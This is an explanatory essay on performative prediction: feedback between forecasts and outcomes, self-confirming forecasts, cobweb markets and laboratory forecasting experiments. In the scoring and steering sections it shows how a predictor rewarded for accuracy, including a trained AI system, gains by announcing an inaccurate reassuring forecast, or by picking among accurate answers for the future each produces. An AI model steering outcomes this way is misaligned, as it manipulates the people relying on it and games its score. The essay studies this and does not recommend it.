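# Positive and negative feedback between predictions and outcomes, and when an AI predictor gains by steering

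## Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions affect the events they describe. People who hear a forecast about prices, elections, traffic or banks can act on it before the event, and their actions may move the result towards or away from the forecast. A forecast of rain, by contrast, has no effect on the rain. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have studied the problem since the 1920s, under names such as self-fulfilling prophecy, reflexive prediction and reactivity. Machine learning researchers took it up around 2020 and call it performativity.

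Suppose a trusted economist forecasts a high price for next year's wheat. Farmers plant more of it, the harvest is large, and the price ends up low. Philosophers usually tell the story in reverse, using a version from Buck (1963). *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes this version, in which the economist predicts a glut and a sharp fall in price, so growers switch land to other purposes and the glut doesn't happen.

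A forecast that a bank will fail can instead cause the failure. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a fictitious Last National Bank that was solvent and flourishing in 1932 when a rumour of insolvency spread. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, the queues alarmed more depositors, and the withdrawals ruined a bank that would otherwise have survived for years.

### The reaction function

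A forecaster announces a prediction p, and an outcome f(p) follows. The outcome may be a quantity, such as a price, or the probability of an event, such as a bank failure. If chance affects the quantity, f(p) is its average. The function f is called the reaction function, and its slope b, the feedback gain, is how much the outcome changes per unit change in the prediction. Feedback is positive if b is above zero, so that the outcome moves in the same direction as the prediction, and negative if b is below zero. A rain forecast has a gain of zero because it doesn't affect the weather.

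A prediction is self-confirming if it is accurate once announced. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, written p* here, so f(p*) = p*. If the reaction function is a straight line, f(p) = a + bp, then setting a + bp equal to p gives a = (1 − b)p, so p* = a/(1 − b).

Suppose a forecast of p dollars per tonne in a wheat market leads to a price of f(p) = 150 − 0.5p. A forecast of 140 then leads to a price of 80, and a forecast of 60 leads to a price of 120. The self-confirming forecast is 150/1.5, or 100. For the bank, suppose an announced failure probability of p leads to an actual probability of f(p) = 0.12 + 0.4p. An announcement of 0.6 then leads to 0.36, and an announcement of zero leads to 0.12. The self-confirming announcement is 0.12/0.6, or 0.2.

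The gain also determines how large a forecaster's mistakes look. When f is a straight line, the miss, f(p) − p, equals (1 − b)(p* − p). The wheat forecast of 140 is 40 above the self-confirming value and misses the actual price by 60. The bank forecast of 0.6 is 0.4 above the self-confirming value but misses by only 0.24. Negative feedback therefore makes the miss larger than the forecast's distance from the self-confirming value, while positive feedback with b below 1 makes it smaller. As b approaches 1, a wide range of forecasts will look nearly right. If b is exactly 1, the formula for p* no longer applies, and either every prediction comes true or none does.

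The slope compares one announcement with another, whereas much of the literature compares an announcement with silence. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction weakly self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely than staying silent would, and weakly self-frustrating if publishing it makes the event less likely. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the bank would fail with probability 0.15 if nobody published a forecast. A public estimate of 0.05 lowers that probability to 0.14, so the forecast is weakly self-frustrating even though the gain is positive throughout.

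### Can a public prediction be correct?

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome, and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). He compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on until Dover, and so on without end.

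The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. According to *An epistemic free-riding problem?* (2004), Popper insisted that social scientists who belong to the society they study are liable to affect it in ways that invalidate their own claims.

Merton was concerned with the opposite danger, that a prediction comes true when it should not have. His self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief, which leads people to act in ways that make it true. (He mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.) After a bank run, for example, the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) makes this confusion part of the definition. At least some of the people involved must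 think that their belief merely reflected reality, when it helped to create it. Kopec argues that if an announcement is enough by itself to bring about an event, the event is no evidence for the theory behind the announcement, because it would follow whether the theory was sound or worthless. Calling a prediction "self-confirming" therefore means that it proves accurate, whether or not the forecaster had good reasons for it.

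Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Forecasts may well change outcomes, but farmers act on the wheat forecast of 100 and it still comes true. Two papers made this point generally in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with prices. Herbert Simon dealt with elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). Both papers relied on L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that at least one self-confirming prediction exists if the outcome must lie between two finite bounds and f is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps.

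When the prediction is a single number, a picture can prove that a continuous reaction function has at least one self-confirming prediction. The announced prediction runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom of a square, and the outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the points where the two are equal. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no outcome is above 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, and each meeting point is a self-confirming prediction. The argument works whether the curve rises or falls, so it covers both positive and negative feedback.

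Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked its assumptions. Harel lists several cases where one of these, continuity, seems to fail. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. Pollsters publish rounded figures. Shoppers who would pay $39.99 may refuse to pay $40. Harel concludes that a correct public prediction might be impossible where people react to forecasts in such ways, and that someone would have to check each case.

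This is right as mathematics, but I would expect it to matter much less under positive feedback than under negative.

The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and it can cross without touching the diagonal only by jumping downward. If f never falls, a self-confirming prediction exists however many jumps there are. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) uses in place of Brouwer's. Under negative feedback, a jump can remove the fixed point, but the forecaster can still make a prediction that differs from the outcome by no more than the size of the jump. For a poll rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, that jump is usually very small.

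The jump is as large as possible in the case of Holmes and Moriarty. Suppose a published forecast gives probability p that Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty goes wherever the forecast makes Holmes more likely to be, and Holmes does the opposite of what it suggests. Then f(p) is 1 for every p below one half and 0 for every p above it, so the curve jumps over the diagonal. But if Holmes tosses a fair coin when the forecast is exactly one half, that forecast is correct.

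Even if a correct prediction exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding p* requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. A half-believed forecast has a different reaction function from a fully believed one, and so generally a different p*. Harel adds that people sometimes respond with inventions nobody could have foreseen, though he accepts that these spoil unpublished predictions as well. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Even so, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating public predictions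 have, in principle, at least one correct alternative.

### Scoring, learning and steering

The 1954 theorem is about what a forecaster could announce. Whether a forecaster would gain by announcing it depends on how someone scores the forecasts. A common score for probabilities is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with the result coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event has a fixed probability q, the expected Brier loss of announcing p is

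(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, and makes it zero by announcing q. This scoring rule is proper, which means that honesty is optimal when the forecast cannot affect the event.

Once the forecast does affect the event, f(p) takes the place of q, and the expected loss becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The second term measures the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster can now change. At the bank, the self-confirming announcement of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.16. Announcing zero is inaccurate, since the bank will then fail with probability 0.12, but the expected loss is only 0.12. The announcement reassures depositors, which makes the bank safer and its fate easier to predict. The wheat forecaster can't reduce uncertainty this way if the price varies around its average by the same amount whatever the forecast. Under squared error, the accurate forecast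 of 100 then also has the lowest expected loss.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) names the two kinds of success that differ in the bank example. The paper covers predictive models that an organisation trains on data, deploys, and retrains on the data that follow. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every candidate model is scored on the data that its own deployment would produce. If the bank forecast is a model with a single adjustable number, 0.2 is performatively stable and zero is performatively optimal. Stability requires only the best fit that the form of the model allows, so a crude model can be stable and still inaccurate about individual cases.

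Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a predictor's loss into two parts. The first is the loss that a new prediction would have under current conditions. The second is the change in that loss when conditions respond to the new prediction. Reducing the first part is learning. Reducing the second is steering, which lowers the loss by changing the outcome rather than describing it better. Suppose the bank's forecaster has been announcing a 0.2 probability of failure and switches to zero. If the true probability stayed at 0.2, the expected loss would rise from 0.16 to 0.20, so the switch is worse in terms of learning. But the switch lowers the true probability to 0.12, which reduces the loss by 0.08, to 0.12. This is less than the original 0.16.

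Not every predictor can steer what it predicts. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any action available to it could cause. They prove that this power, together with how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data, limits how much a firm can gain from steering. They also distinguish fitting a model to historical data from looking for the model that will do best after deployment, through randomised experiments or an explicit model of how people respond. Their example of steering is a video platform that rewards creators for consistency, so that the popularity of their videos becomes easier to predict.

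Any case of feedback raises three separate questions. The first is whether a self-confirming prediction exists and whether it is the only one, since some reaction functions cross the diagonal several times. The second is whether a forecaster who does not know f can learn to make such a prediction. The forecaster can correct each forecast by some share w of the last error, so that the next forecast is p + w(f(p) − p). This rule can settle only at a self-confirming prediction, but it may never settle. The third is whether a predictor rewarded for accuracy gains from leaving a self-confirming prediction, or from choosing among several. The answers can differ within one example. In the bank example, there is exactly one self-confirming forecast, but a predictor with the Brier loss does better by abandoning it.

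A predictor is manipulative, in the sense used here, if its choice of report depends on the report's effect on the outcome beyond what accuracy requires. Influence alone is not manipulation. Heitzig, writing about AI systems that only answer questions, notes that people consult such a system precisely because they want its answer to influence them. A forecaster who works out how depositors will react, in order to find the one number that will be true, is still only describing. The difficulty begins when more than one report would be accurate. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks for her startup's chance of success, where answering 0.1 would make the chance 0.1 and answering 0.9 would make it 0.9. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either answer, and a system that picks one because of the future it would bring about is steering.

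A predictor can be manipulative without malice or consciousness. A training procedure that tries different announcements and keeps whichever scores best would settle on zero for the bank, even if nothing in the system represented depositors.

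## The cobweb market: negative feedback and the speed of learning

Economists studying farm prices first worked out how people might learn a self-confirming prediction. A farmer who breeds sows today sells the pigs many months later, so the decision to breed depends on a forecast of the price. If pork prices are high and farmers expect them to stay high, they all breed more pigs, the pigs reach the market together, and the price falls. Farmers then cut their herds, and the price rises again. Economists call this pattern the hog cycle.

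*The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) gives the standard account, which separates swings that grow, shrink or repeat. Henry Schultz, Jan Tinbergen and Umberto Ricci had each published a version in 1930, according to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023). The theorem gets its name from the cobweb-shaped path that price and quantity trace on a supply and demand diagram.

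Ezekiel set three conditions for using the theorem. First, producers respond only to price, expect today's price to last and ignore their own effect on the market. Second, production takes at least one full period. Third, the supply on hand sets the price. Real crops fit these conditions loosely. For example, farmers can plough under a crop they have already planted, and the weather may affect the harvest more than the planting decision does.

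### From supply and demand to a reaction function

In this market, p is the price that farmers expect on average, so nobody needs to publish a forecast. f(p) is the average price that results when they sell.

Suppose buyers take D − d × price tonnes and farmers bring S + s × p tonnes, where d and s are positive. The crop can't be stored, so the price must adjust until buyers take all of it:

D − d × f(p) = S + s × p

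f(p) = (D − S)/d − (s/d) × p

This is the straight line a + bp, with a = (D − S)/d and b = −s/d. The gain is negative because a higher expected price brings more of the crop to market, which lowers the actual price. It is strongly negative if farmers respond a lot to price and buyers respond little, since clearing a glut then takes a large price cut. *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) derives the same line from the decisions of many small profit-maximising firms, with random shocks to supply and demand.

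The earlier wheat example, f(p) = 150 − 0.5p, fits a market where buyers take 400 − 2 × price thousand tonnes and farmers supply 100 + p thousand tonnes. At the self-confirming price of 100, both amounts are 200 thousand tonnes.

### Expecting the last price again

Under naive expectations, farmers assume that the last price will recur. If their forecast is 10 dollars above p*, the price is p* + 10b dollars, and that price becomes the next forecast. Each period therefore multiplies the forecast's deviation from p* by b. The forecasts converge if b lies between −1 and 1. At b = −1 the market alternates forever between two prices, and below −1 the swings grow. With b = −2, a forecast 10 dollars too high leads to one 20 dollars too low and then one 40 dollars too high.

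In 1925 the American economist Henry Ludwell Moore estimated supply and demand curves for potatoes. He believed that such a market would return to balance after a disturbance, but Ricci pointed out that Moore's own estimates implied ever larger swings. In the figures Poitras gives, an extra unit of price reduced demand by 0.702 units and raised supply in the next period by 0.801, so b was about −1.14. Ricci also showed that slightly different estimates would give a steady cycle or a shrinking one.

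Growing swings can't continue for long in a real market. Norman Buchanan argued in 1939 that farmers' losses would exceed their profits if the swings kept growing. Supply and demand may also be curved, so that b changes as the price moves away from p*.

Farm cycles are weaker evidence for naive forecasting than they may seem. With negative feedback and no outside shocks, naive forecasts produce a price peak every two production periods. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, noted that the peaks for several commodities were more than three periods apart. Ezekiel's graph of cattle prices would fit the cobweb theorem only if cattle took five to seven years to produce. Random shocks can also generate fairly regular cycles without bad forecasts. Muth warned against reading too much into these cycle lengths, because shocks that persist from one period to the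 next also lengthen cycles.

Surveys fit the naive rule less well. Under negative feedback, naive farmers who expect an above-average price always get a below-average one, so expected and actual prices should move in opposite directions. In the surveys of firms that Muth cites, the two moved in the same direction. Earl Heady and Donald Kaldor found that the average expectations of the farmers they studied were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation.

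### Correcting part of the error

Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, instead assumed that farmers move their forecast only part of the way from its old value, p, to the latest price, f(p). Their next forecast is p + w(f(p) − p), the rule introduced earlier. A weight of w = 1 gives naive expectations, and a smaller w gives slower updating.

Since the miss is (1 − b)(p* − p), correcting a share w of it multiplies the distance from p* by

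1 − w(1 − b).

The forecasts converge if this factor lies between −1 and 1. If b is below 1, they converge for any positive w below 2/(1 − b). With b = −2 this limit is 2/3, so naive forecasts (w = 1) diverge, but forecasts with w = 1/2 converge. If b is above 1, the factor is greater than 1 for every positive w, so the forecasts do not converge.

The table shows four markets in which the first forecast is 10 above p*. Each entry lists the distances of the first four forecasts from p*.

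| Gain b | Naive, w = 1 | Adaptive, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10, −20, 40, −80 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| −0.95 | 10, −9.5, 9.03, −8.57 | 10, 0.25, 0.006, 0.0002 |
| 0.95 | 10, 9.5, 9.03, 8.57 | 10, 9.75, 9.51, 9.27 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 |

Naive forecasters learn equally fast at b = −0.95 and b = 0.95, taking 72 steps to get within 0.25 of p*. When they halve the weight, the factor becomes 0.025 with negative feedback and 0.975 with positive feedback, so they need one step in the first market and 146 in the second.

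Forecasters learn faster under negative feedback because their forecasts miss the price by more. At b = −0.95, a forecast 10 above p* misses the price by 19.5, so correcting half of the miss takes the forecast almost to p*. At b = 0.95, the same forecast misses by only 0.5, so the forecasters see very little error to correct even though they are just as wrong about p*.

With b = 1.2, forecasters who correct their errors move further from p*. A forecast 10 above p* produces a price 12 above p*, so the forecast looks too low and they raise it. A smaller w only slows this movement. Slower updating can therefore make forecasts converge to p* under negative feedback of any strength, but not under positive feedback above 1.

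How much slower the updating must be depends on b, and real farmers might not update slowly enough. Nerlove estimated his model for cotton, wheat and corn in the United States from 1909 to 1932. Poitras reports that the cotton and corn markets appeared stable, but the wheat market did not. Nerlove found the wheat result hard to believe, and suggested that demand might be unresponsive only at the prices of those years. Buyers might respond much more at lower prices, which would bring b closer to zero.

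### Learning from all past prices

Farmers who don't know b can't work out how small w must be, but they can instead give each new price less weight than the one before. If they forecast the average of all past prices, the first price gets a weight of 1 when it arrives, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. *Memory, Market Stability and the Nonlinear Cobweb Theorem* (Gaffney and Pearce, 2004) recounts J. A. Carlson's 1968 proof that the linear cobweb market then converges for any b below 1, however negative.

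If b = −2 and the first forecast is 10 above p*, the first price is 20 below p*. The second forecast is then also 20 below p*, so the second price is 40 above it. The average of these two prices is 10 above p*, and so is the third forecast, which makes the third price 20 below p*. The average of all three prices is exactly p*.

The early swings can still be large. With b = −5, the forecasts differ from p* by 10, −50, 100, −100, 50, −10 and finally 0. Farmers might go bankrupt before the market settles, even though the theorem guarantees that it eventually will.

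Gaffney and Pearce show that the weights don't have to be 1/n. With ordinary supply and demand curves and a price at which nobody buys, the market converges to p* if the weights shrink towards zero and their sum grows without limit. The shrinking weights eventually stop the overshooting, and the growing sum ensures that the corrections don't shrink too fast for farmers to reach p*.

If the sum of the weights is finite, forecasts can settle on a wrong price. In the wheat market with b = −0.5, suppose farmers start 10 too high and use weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their forecasts settle about 4.2 above p*, and the price then comes in about 6.3 below the forecast every year. Prices barely change, but only because the farmers have almost stopped revising their forecasts. Carlson found a similar failure when farmers gave older prices more weight than recent ones.

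Farmers can benefit from averaging even a limited number of past prices. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad find in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* that forecasts based on a longer period stabilise prices. In the linear market, if farmers forecast with the average of the last L prices, the price converges when b lies between −L and 1. A three-year average is therefore enough for b = −2. The upper limit stays at 1 however many years farmers include.

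A more sophisticated farmer might also use data on costs, such as the price of feed. In least-squares learning, the farmer fits a line relating past prices to these other variables, choosing the coefficients that minimize the squared errors, and refits it each period. With no other variables, this is the same as averaging past prices. Evans and McGough report a theorem, due to Margaret Bray and N. E. Savin and to Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent, that least-squares learning converges with probability 1 if b is below 1 and with probability 0 if b is above 1.

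Economists usually obtain this condition by a shortcut called expectational stability, or E-stability. Evans and Honkapohja (1994), in *Learning, convergence, and stability with multiple rational expectations equilibria*, describe learning with a differential equation. For a forecast of a single number it is

dp/dτ = f(p) − p.

The forecast p moves continuously towards the price it produces, at a speed equal to the current miss. Notional time τ measures the progress of learning, not calendar years. If the reaction function is a straight line with slope b, the miss is (1 − b)(p* − p), so the distance from p* is proportional to e^(−(1−b)τ). The distance shrinks to zero if b is below 1 and grows if b is above 1. Strongly negative feedback doesn't prevent convergence here, because a forecast that moves continuously can't jump over p*. If the reaction function is curved, the same test applies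 near each self-confirming prediction, using the slope at that point.

Real forecasts move in steps, but the steps get smaller as data accumulate. After t periods, a new price moves the estimate by only about 1/t of the forecast error. The estimates then follow the differential equation closely, and random shocks largely average out. Each period advances notional time, the time variable in the equation, by about 1/t.

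This also explains why learning from the whole record can be slow. A thousand years of annual prices amount to only about seven units of notional time. With b = 0.95, farmers who start 10 away from p* and average all past prices will still be about 6.9 away after a thousand years. Convergence for b below 1 is guaranteed only in the infinite long run, so when b is close to 1, the guarantee is of little use for predicting what a market will do within a human lifetime.

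A shrinking weight also makes forecasters slow to notice when the market changes. Economists who fit learning models to quarterly data therefore often use a constant weight, typically between 0.01 and 0.05 for forecasts one period ahead, according to Evans and McGough. With a weight of 0.05, learning is stable for any b between −39 and 1. But under any constant weight, random shocks keep moving the forecasts around p*.

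Evans and McGough note that people in forecasting experiments often appear to use simple rules such as naive and adaptive expectations. The arithmetic also applies to non-human forecasters, such as a model that an organisation retrains on data the model has influenced.

### Starting at the self-confirming price

Muth thought economists were assuming too little rationality. Under his hypothesis of rational expectations, firms' forecasts on average match the predictions of the correct economic theory. In the cobweb market, this means the price farmers expect must equal the average price their expectation produces, so they expect p* from the start. Bad weather still moves the price, but forecasting errors no longer cause a cycle.

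Muth argued mainly that systematic errors create an opportunity for profit. If an economist could predict prices much better than farmers do, she could run a farm or sell them forecasts. Such opportunities disappear only when farmers' expectations match the theory's predictions. Muth did not assume that farmers solve equations, and he allowed individual farmers to be wrong as long as their errors mostly cancel out.

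Rational forecasters may still look like adaptive ones. Muth showed that if each supply shock moves p* permanently, the best forecast is an average of past prices with steadily declining weights, which is Nerlove's rule with a particular value of w. In the notation used here, that value is 1/(1 − b), which makes the factor 1 − w(1 − b) zero. With b = −2, a farmer should correct one third of each miss, because the price overreacts to the shock at first and one third of the miss will last.

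The profit argument explains why farmers would want to find p*, but not how they could all find it at once. If the other farmers are naive, p* is the wrong forecast. Suppose b = −2 and the last price was 10 above p*. Naive farmers expect that price again, so the next price will be 20 below p*, and a clever farmer should forecast that. Evans and McGough describe rational expectations as an equilibrium idea, meaning that in general they are rational for one farmer only if the others have them too.

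Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, examined whether farmers could reach p* by reasoning alone. In the wheat market, nobody expects a price below zero, so farmers will supply at least 100 thousand tonnes and the price can't exceed 150. A farmer who knows this also knows that the others won't plant for a price above 150, so the price can't fall below 75. If nobody expects less than 75, the price can't exceed 112.5, and if nobody expects more than 112.5, it can't fall below 93.75. Further rounds of this reasoning narrow the range toward 100.

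Each round of reasoning multiplies the range of possible prices by the size of b, here 0.5. The reasoning therefore works only if b lies between −1 and 0, which is also when the naive rule works in a market with ordinary supply and demand. With b = −2 the range never narrows, and the farmers' reasoning can't rule out any price between zero and the price at which nobody buys. Averaging past prices would still work in that market, so farmers can learn from experience a price they could not have deduced, provided they adjust their predictions slowly enough.

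### Why farmers don't steer

No farmer in this model can gain by steering, because the farmers determine the price together and each one has almost no effect on it. With 10,000 equal farmers and b = −2, one farmer who raises a forecast by 10 dollars and plants accordingly lowers the market price by 0.2 cents, so each farmer can only try to predict the price. The models of Guesnerie and of Evans and McGough make the effect exactly zero by treating producers as a continuum, in which each one is infinitely small.

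But a forecaster whom everyone reads can change thousands of planting decisions with one announcement. Muth mentions that Gerald Dean and Earl Heady proposed more government forecasting in 1958 to offset the growing instability of hog prices. Muth expected a public prediction to have no substantial effect unless it drew on inside information, because rational firms would already have taken anything else it contained into account.

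Official forecasts do affect prices. *The Impact of Public Information on Commodity Market Performance*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, tested how the department's corn harvest projections affect corn futures, which are contracts to buy or sell corn at a later date. A projection moved the futures price closer to the eventual October harvest price, and the effect lasted for several days. This shows that a large forecaster can move a market in a way that no single farmer can. The result is consistent with Muth, since the department may have information that traders lack.

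Whether such a forecaster gains from steering depends on what its employer rewards. If the wheat forecaster is rewarded only for low squared error, it may have no reason to forecast a price other than 100, but an employer may also care about steady prices. Smyth (1973), in *Effect of Public Price Forecasts on Market Price Variation*, studied imperfect public forecasts in a cobweb market with random shocks. The forecasts made prices steadier, but those that steadied prices most were not always the most accurate. A government could therefore get different forecasts by rewarding stable prices than by rewarding accuracy.

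## Laboratory markets with equal and opposite feedback

Naive forecasters learn equally fast at b = 0.95 and b = −0.95, but people may use other rules, and their rules may differ between markets. Field data can hardly show whether the sign of the feedback changes how people forecast, because the markets for pigs and for shares also differ in many other ways.

In February 2003, economists at the University of Amsterdam ran an experiment with two price rules that differed only in sign. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment, and their earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes the set-up in more detail. The 78 participants, mostly students of economics and related subjects, formed 13 markets of six people,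 and each market ran for 50 periods. In six markets the participants advised producers of a good that can't be stored, as in the cobweb model, and in the other seven they advised traders in an asset such as a stock.

Each period, everyone forecast the next price, and a computer calculated the actual price from the average of the six forecasts:

negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise

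positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise

The gain b is therefore about −0.95 in the negative-feedback market and 0.95 in the positive-feedback market, and p* is 60 in both. The noise had a standard deviation of half a euro.

Participants earned money only for accuracy. A perfect forecast paid half a euro, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. Participants could see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's forecasts. The instructions described the market in words and left out the formula because the researchers didn't want 60 to be an obvious forecast.

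### Quick agreement on a wrong price

Under negative feedback, prices swung widely at first and then settled close to 60, in most markets well before the tenth period. Under positive feedback, participants agreed almost at once, but not on 60. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) describes a market where forecasts converged on a price near 30 within two or three periods, after which the price moved slowly up and down around 60. In most of the positive-feedback markets these swings seemed to be shrinking, but in two of them the price mostly stayed above 60, and it was unclear whether it would ever settle.

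Heemeijer and colleagues measured how soon most participants could forecast the price well. At least four of the six participants had come within 5 percent of the price by period 4 in every positive-feedback market and by period 8 in every negative-feedback market. Participants learned to predict the price sooner under positive feedback, even though the price stayed further from p*.

Naive forecasters who began at 30 would still be about 18 euros from p* after ten periods and almost 3 euros away in the last period, whether the feedback was positive or negative. People did much better than this benchmark under negative feedback, but often did worse under positive feedback because they overshot.

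### Why a shared error goes unnoticed

As in the earlier examples, if all participants make the same forecast, it misses the price by 1 − b times its distance from p*, apart from noise. Suppose all six forecast 30. Under positive feedback, 1 − b is 1/21, so the price is 31.43 and they miss by 1.43. Under negative feedback, 1 − b is 41/21, so the price is 88.57 and they miss by 58.57, 41 times as much. The first group would earn 96 percent of the maximum and the second group nothing, although their forecasts are equally far from p*.

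Under positive feedback, an error that everyone shares is therefore hard to notice. If everyone forecasts 50, they miss the price by only 0.48, about as much as the noise would move it. The payment rule barely penalized such errors either. A shared forecast earned something if it was within 147 euros of p* under positive feedback, compared with within 3.6 euros under negative feedback. Earnings were close to the maximum in nearly all the markets of both kinds, so people in the positive-feedback markets had little reason to think anything was wrong.

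The first few periods of two typical markets show how this affected learning. In period 2, many participants in both markets used the naive rule, forecasting the price they had just seen. Under negative feedback, the price jumped to the other side of 60, and most of them earned nothing. They gave up the rule, and many seem to have switched to averaging past prices and forecasts. Averaging amounts to a lower update weight w, which at b = −0.95 brings forecasts to p* very quickly. Under positive feedback, the naive forecast was nearly right, so participants kept using it.

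### One forecast in six

A participant who knew that p* was 60 would not have earned more by forecasting it. If the other five forecast 30 under positive feedback and she forecasts 60, the average is 35 and the price is 36.2, so she misses by 23.8 and earns nothing. Her most accurate forecast is 31.7. If the others forecast 30 under negative feedback, her most accurate forecast is about 80.5. She is therefore rewarded for forecasting close to the others under positive feedback and far from them under negative feedback.

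Failure to reach 60 therefore reflects a lack of coordination rather than dishonesty. Participants were trying to report what they believed, and payment for accuracy encouraged them to. Adding one euro to a forecast moved the price by only about 16 cents, and the noise was equally large at every price, so no participant could make the price easier to predict by shifting it. The experiment doesn't show what a sole forecaster who knew the reaction function would gain from a deliberate misreport.

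### Which forecasting rules survive

To explain why people used different rules in the two kinds of market, Hommes uses a heuristic-switching model, which he developed with Mikhail Anufriev and William Brock. Forecasters choose among a few simple rules and gradually move towards those with smaller recent errors. The model has four rules:

- The adaptive rule corrects part of the last error, as Nerlove's farmers did.
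- A weak trend rule adds 0.4 times the latest price change to the last price.
- A strong trend rule adds 1.3 times the latest change.
- An anchoring rule starts halfway between the last price and the average of all past prices, then adds the latest change.

Suppose the last two prices were 40 and 44, and everyone uses the strong trend rule. They forecast 44 + 1.3 × 4, or 49.2. Under positive feedback the price is 49.7, so the rule looks very accurate. The next two prices are 57.3 and 66.8, so the price passes 60 without anyone making a noticeable error. Under negative feedback, the same forecast leads to a price of 70.3. The forecasters miss by 21 euros and will soon try another rule.

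In Hommes's simulations, the adaptive rule becomes dominant under negative feedback and brings the price to 60. Under positive feedback, the trend rules remain in use and keep the price swinging. The simulated prices closely match the experimental ones, but the match supports the model less than it seems to, because the rules resemble those researchers had estimated from laboratory forecasts.

A calculation with a single trend rule supports the same conclusion. Suppose everyone forecasts the next price by adding g times the latest price change to the last price. If b is positive but below 1, price swings die out when g × b is below 1. If b is negative, they die out only when the absolute value of b is below 1/(1 + 2g). At b = −0.95, even the weak trend rule makes prices diverge. At b = 0.95, prices converge to p* under the weak rule but not under the strong one.

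### Changing the strength of the feedback

For the strong trend rule, the limit under positive feedback is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. A somewhat weaker positive gain should therefore stabilize the market, even if people keep extrapolating. Two sets of experiments varied the strength of the positive feedback.

In *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) asked why the Amsterdam markets did not settle as fast as a well-known guessing game that also has positive feedback, with b = 0.67. In the game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The self-confirming choice is zero, and groups that play repeatedly usually approach it within four or five rounds.

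They first changed the pay, giving three euros each period to the most accurate forecaster and nothing to the rest. Six markets at b = 0.95 still didn't settle. In six more, they also gave participants the price formula and a worked example, and prices again didn't converge quickly, so ignorance of the formula doesn't explain the drift. Finally, they lowered b to 0.67, kept the formula public and went back to paying for small errors. All six markets reached p* very quickly.

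Sonnemans and Tuinstra found no significant difference in the size of individual forecast errors between the original positive-feedback markets and these three new versions, although distances from p* differed greatly. A reader therefore could not tell from forecast accuracy alone which markets had reached the self-confirming price.

Some participants in the winner-takes-all markets may also have disrupted the price deliberately. Between 39 and 50 percent of participants submitted at least one wild forecast, often 999 or 1000, which threw the price far off course. They may have wanted to confuse competitors and win the next period, but if so, it didn't work. Only 12 of 72 such forecasts were followed by any earnings in the next period, the one in six expected by chance. Far fewer participants did this when pay depended only on their own accuracy.

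Bao and Hommes (2015), in *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, weakened positive feedback by adding negative feedback. In their housing markets, investors who expected higher prices bought more, which raised the price, while builders who expected higher prices built more, which lowered it. The investors' forecasts contributed 0.95 to the gain. Builders contributed nothing in the first version, about −0.10 in the second and −0.24 in the third, so the overall gains were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.71 respectively. The 134 participants had to forecast two periods ahead.

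Bao and Hommes counted a market as settled once the price came within 3 of p* and stayed there. None of the nine markets with either of the two stronger gains settled. In one market without builders, the price reached about 800, or 13 times p*. All six markets with a gain of 0.71 settled, after 27 to 42 periods.

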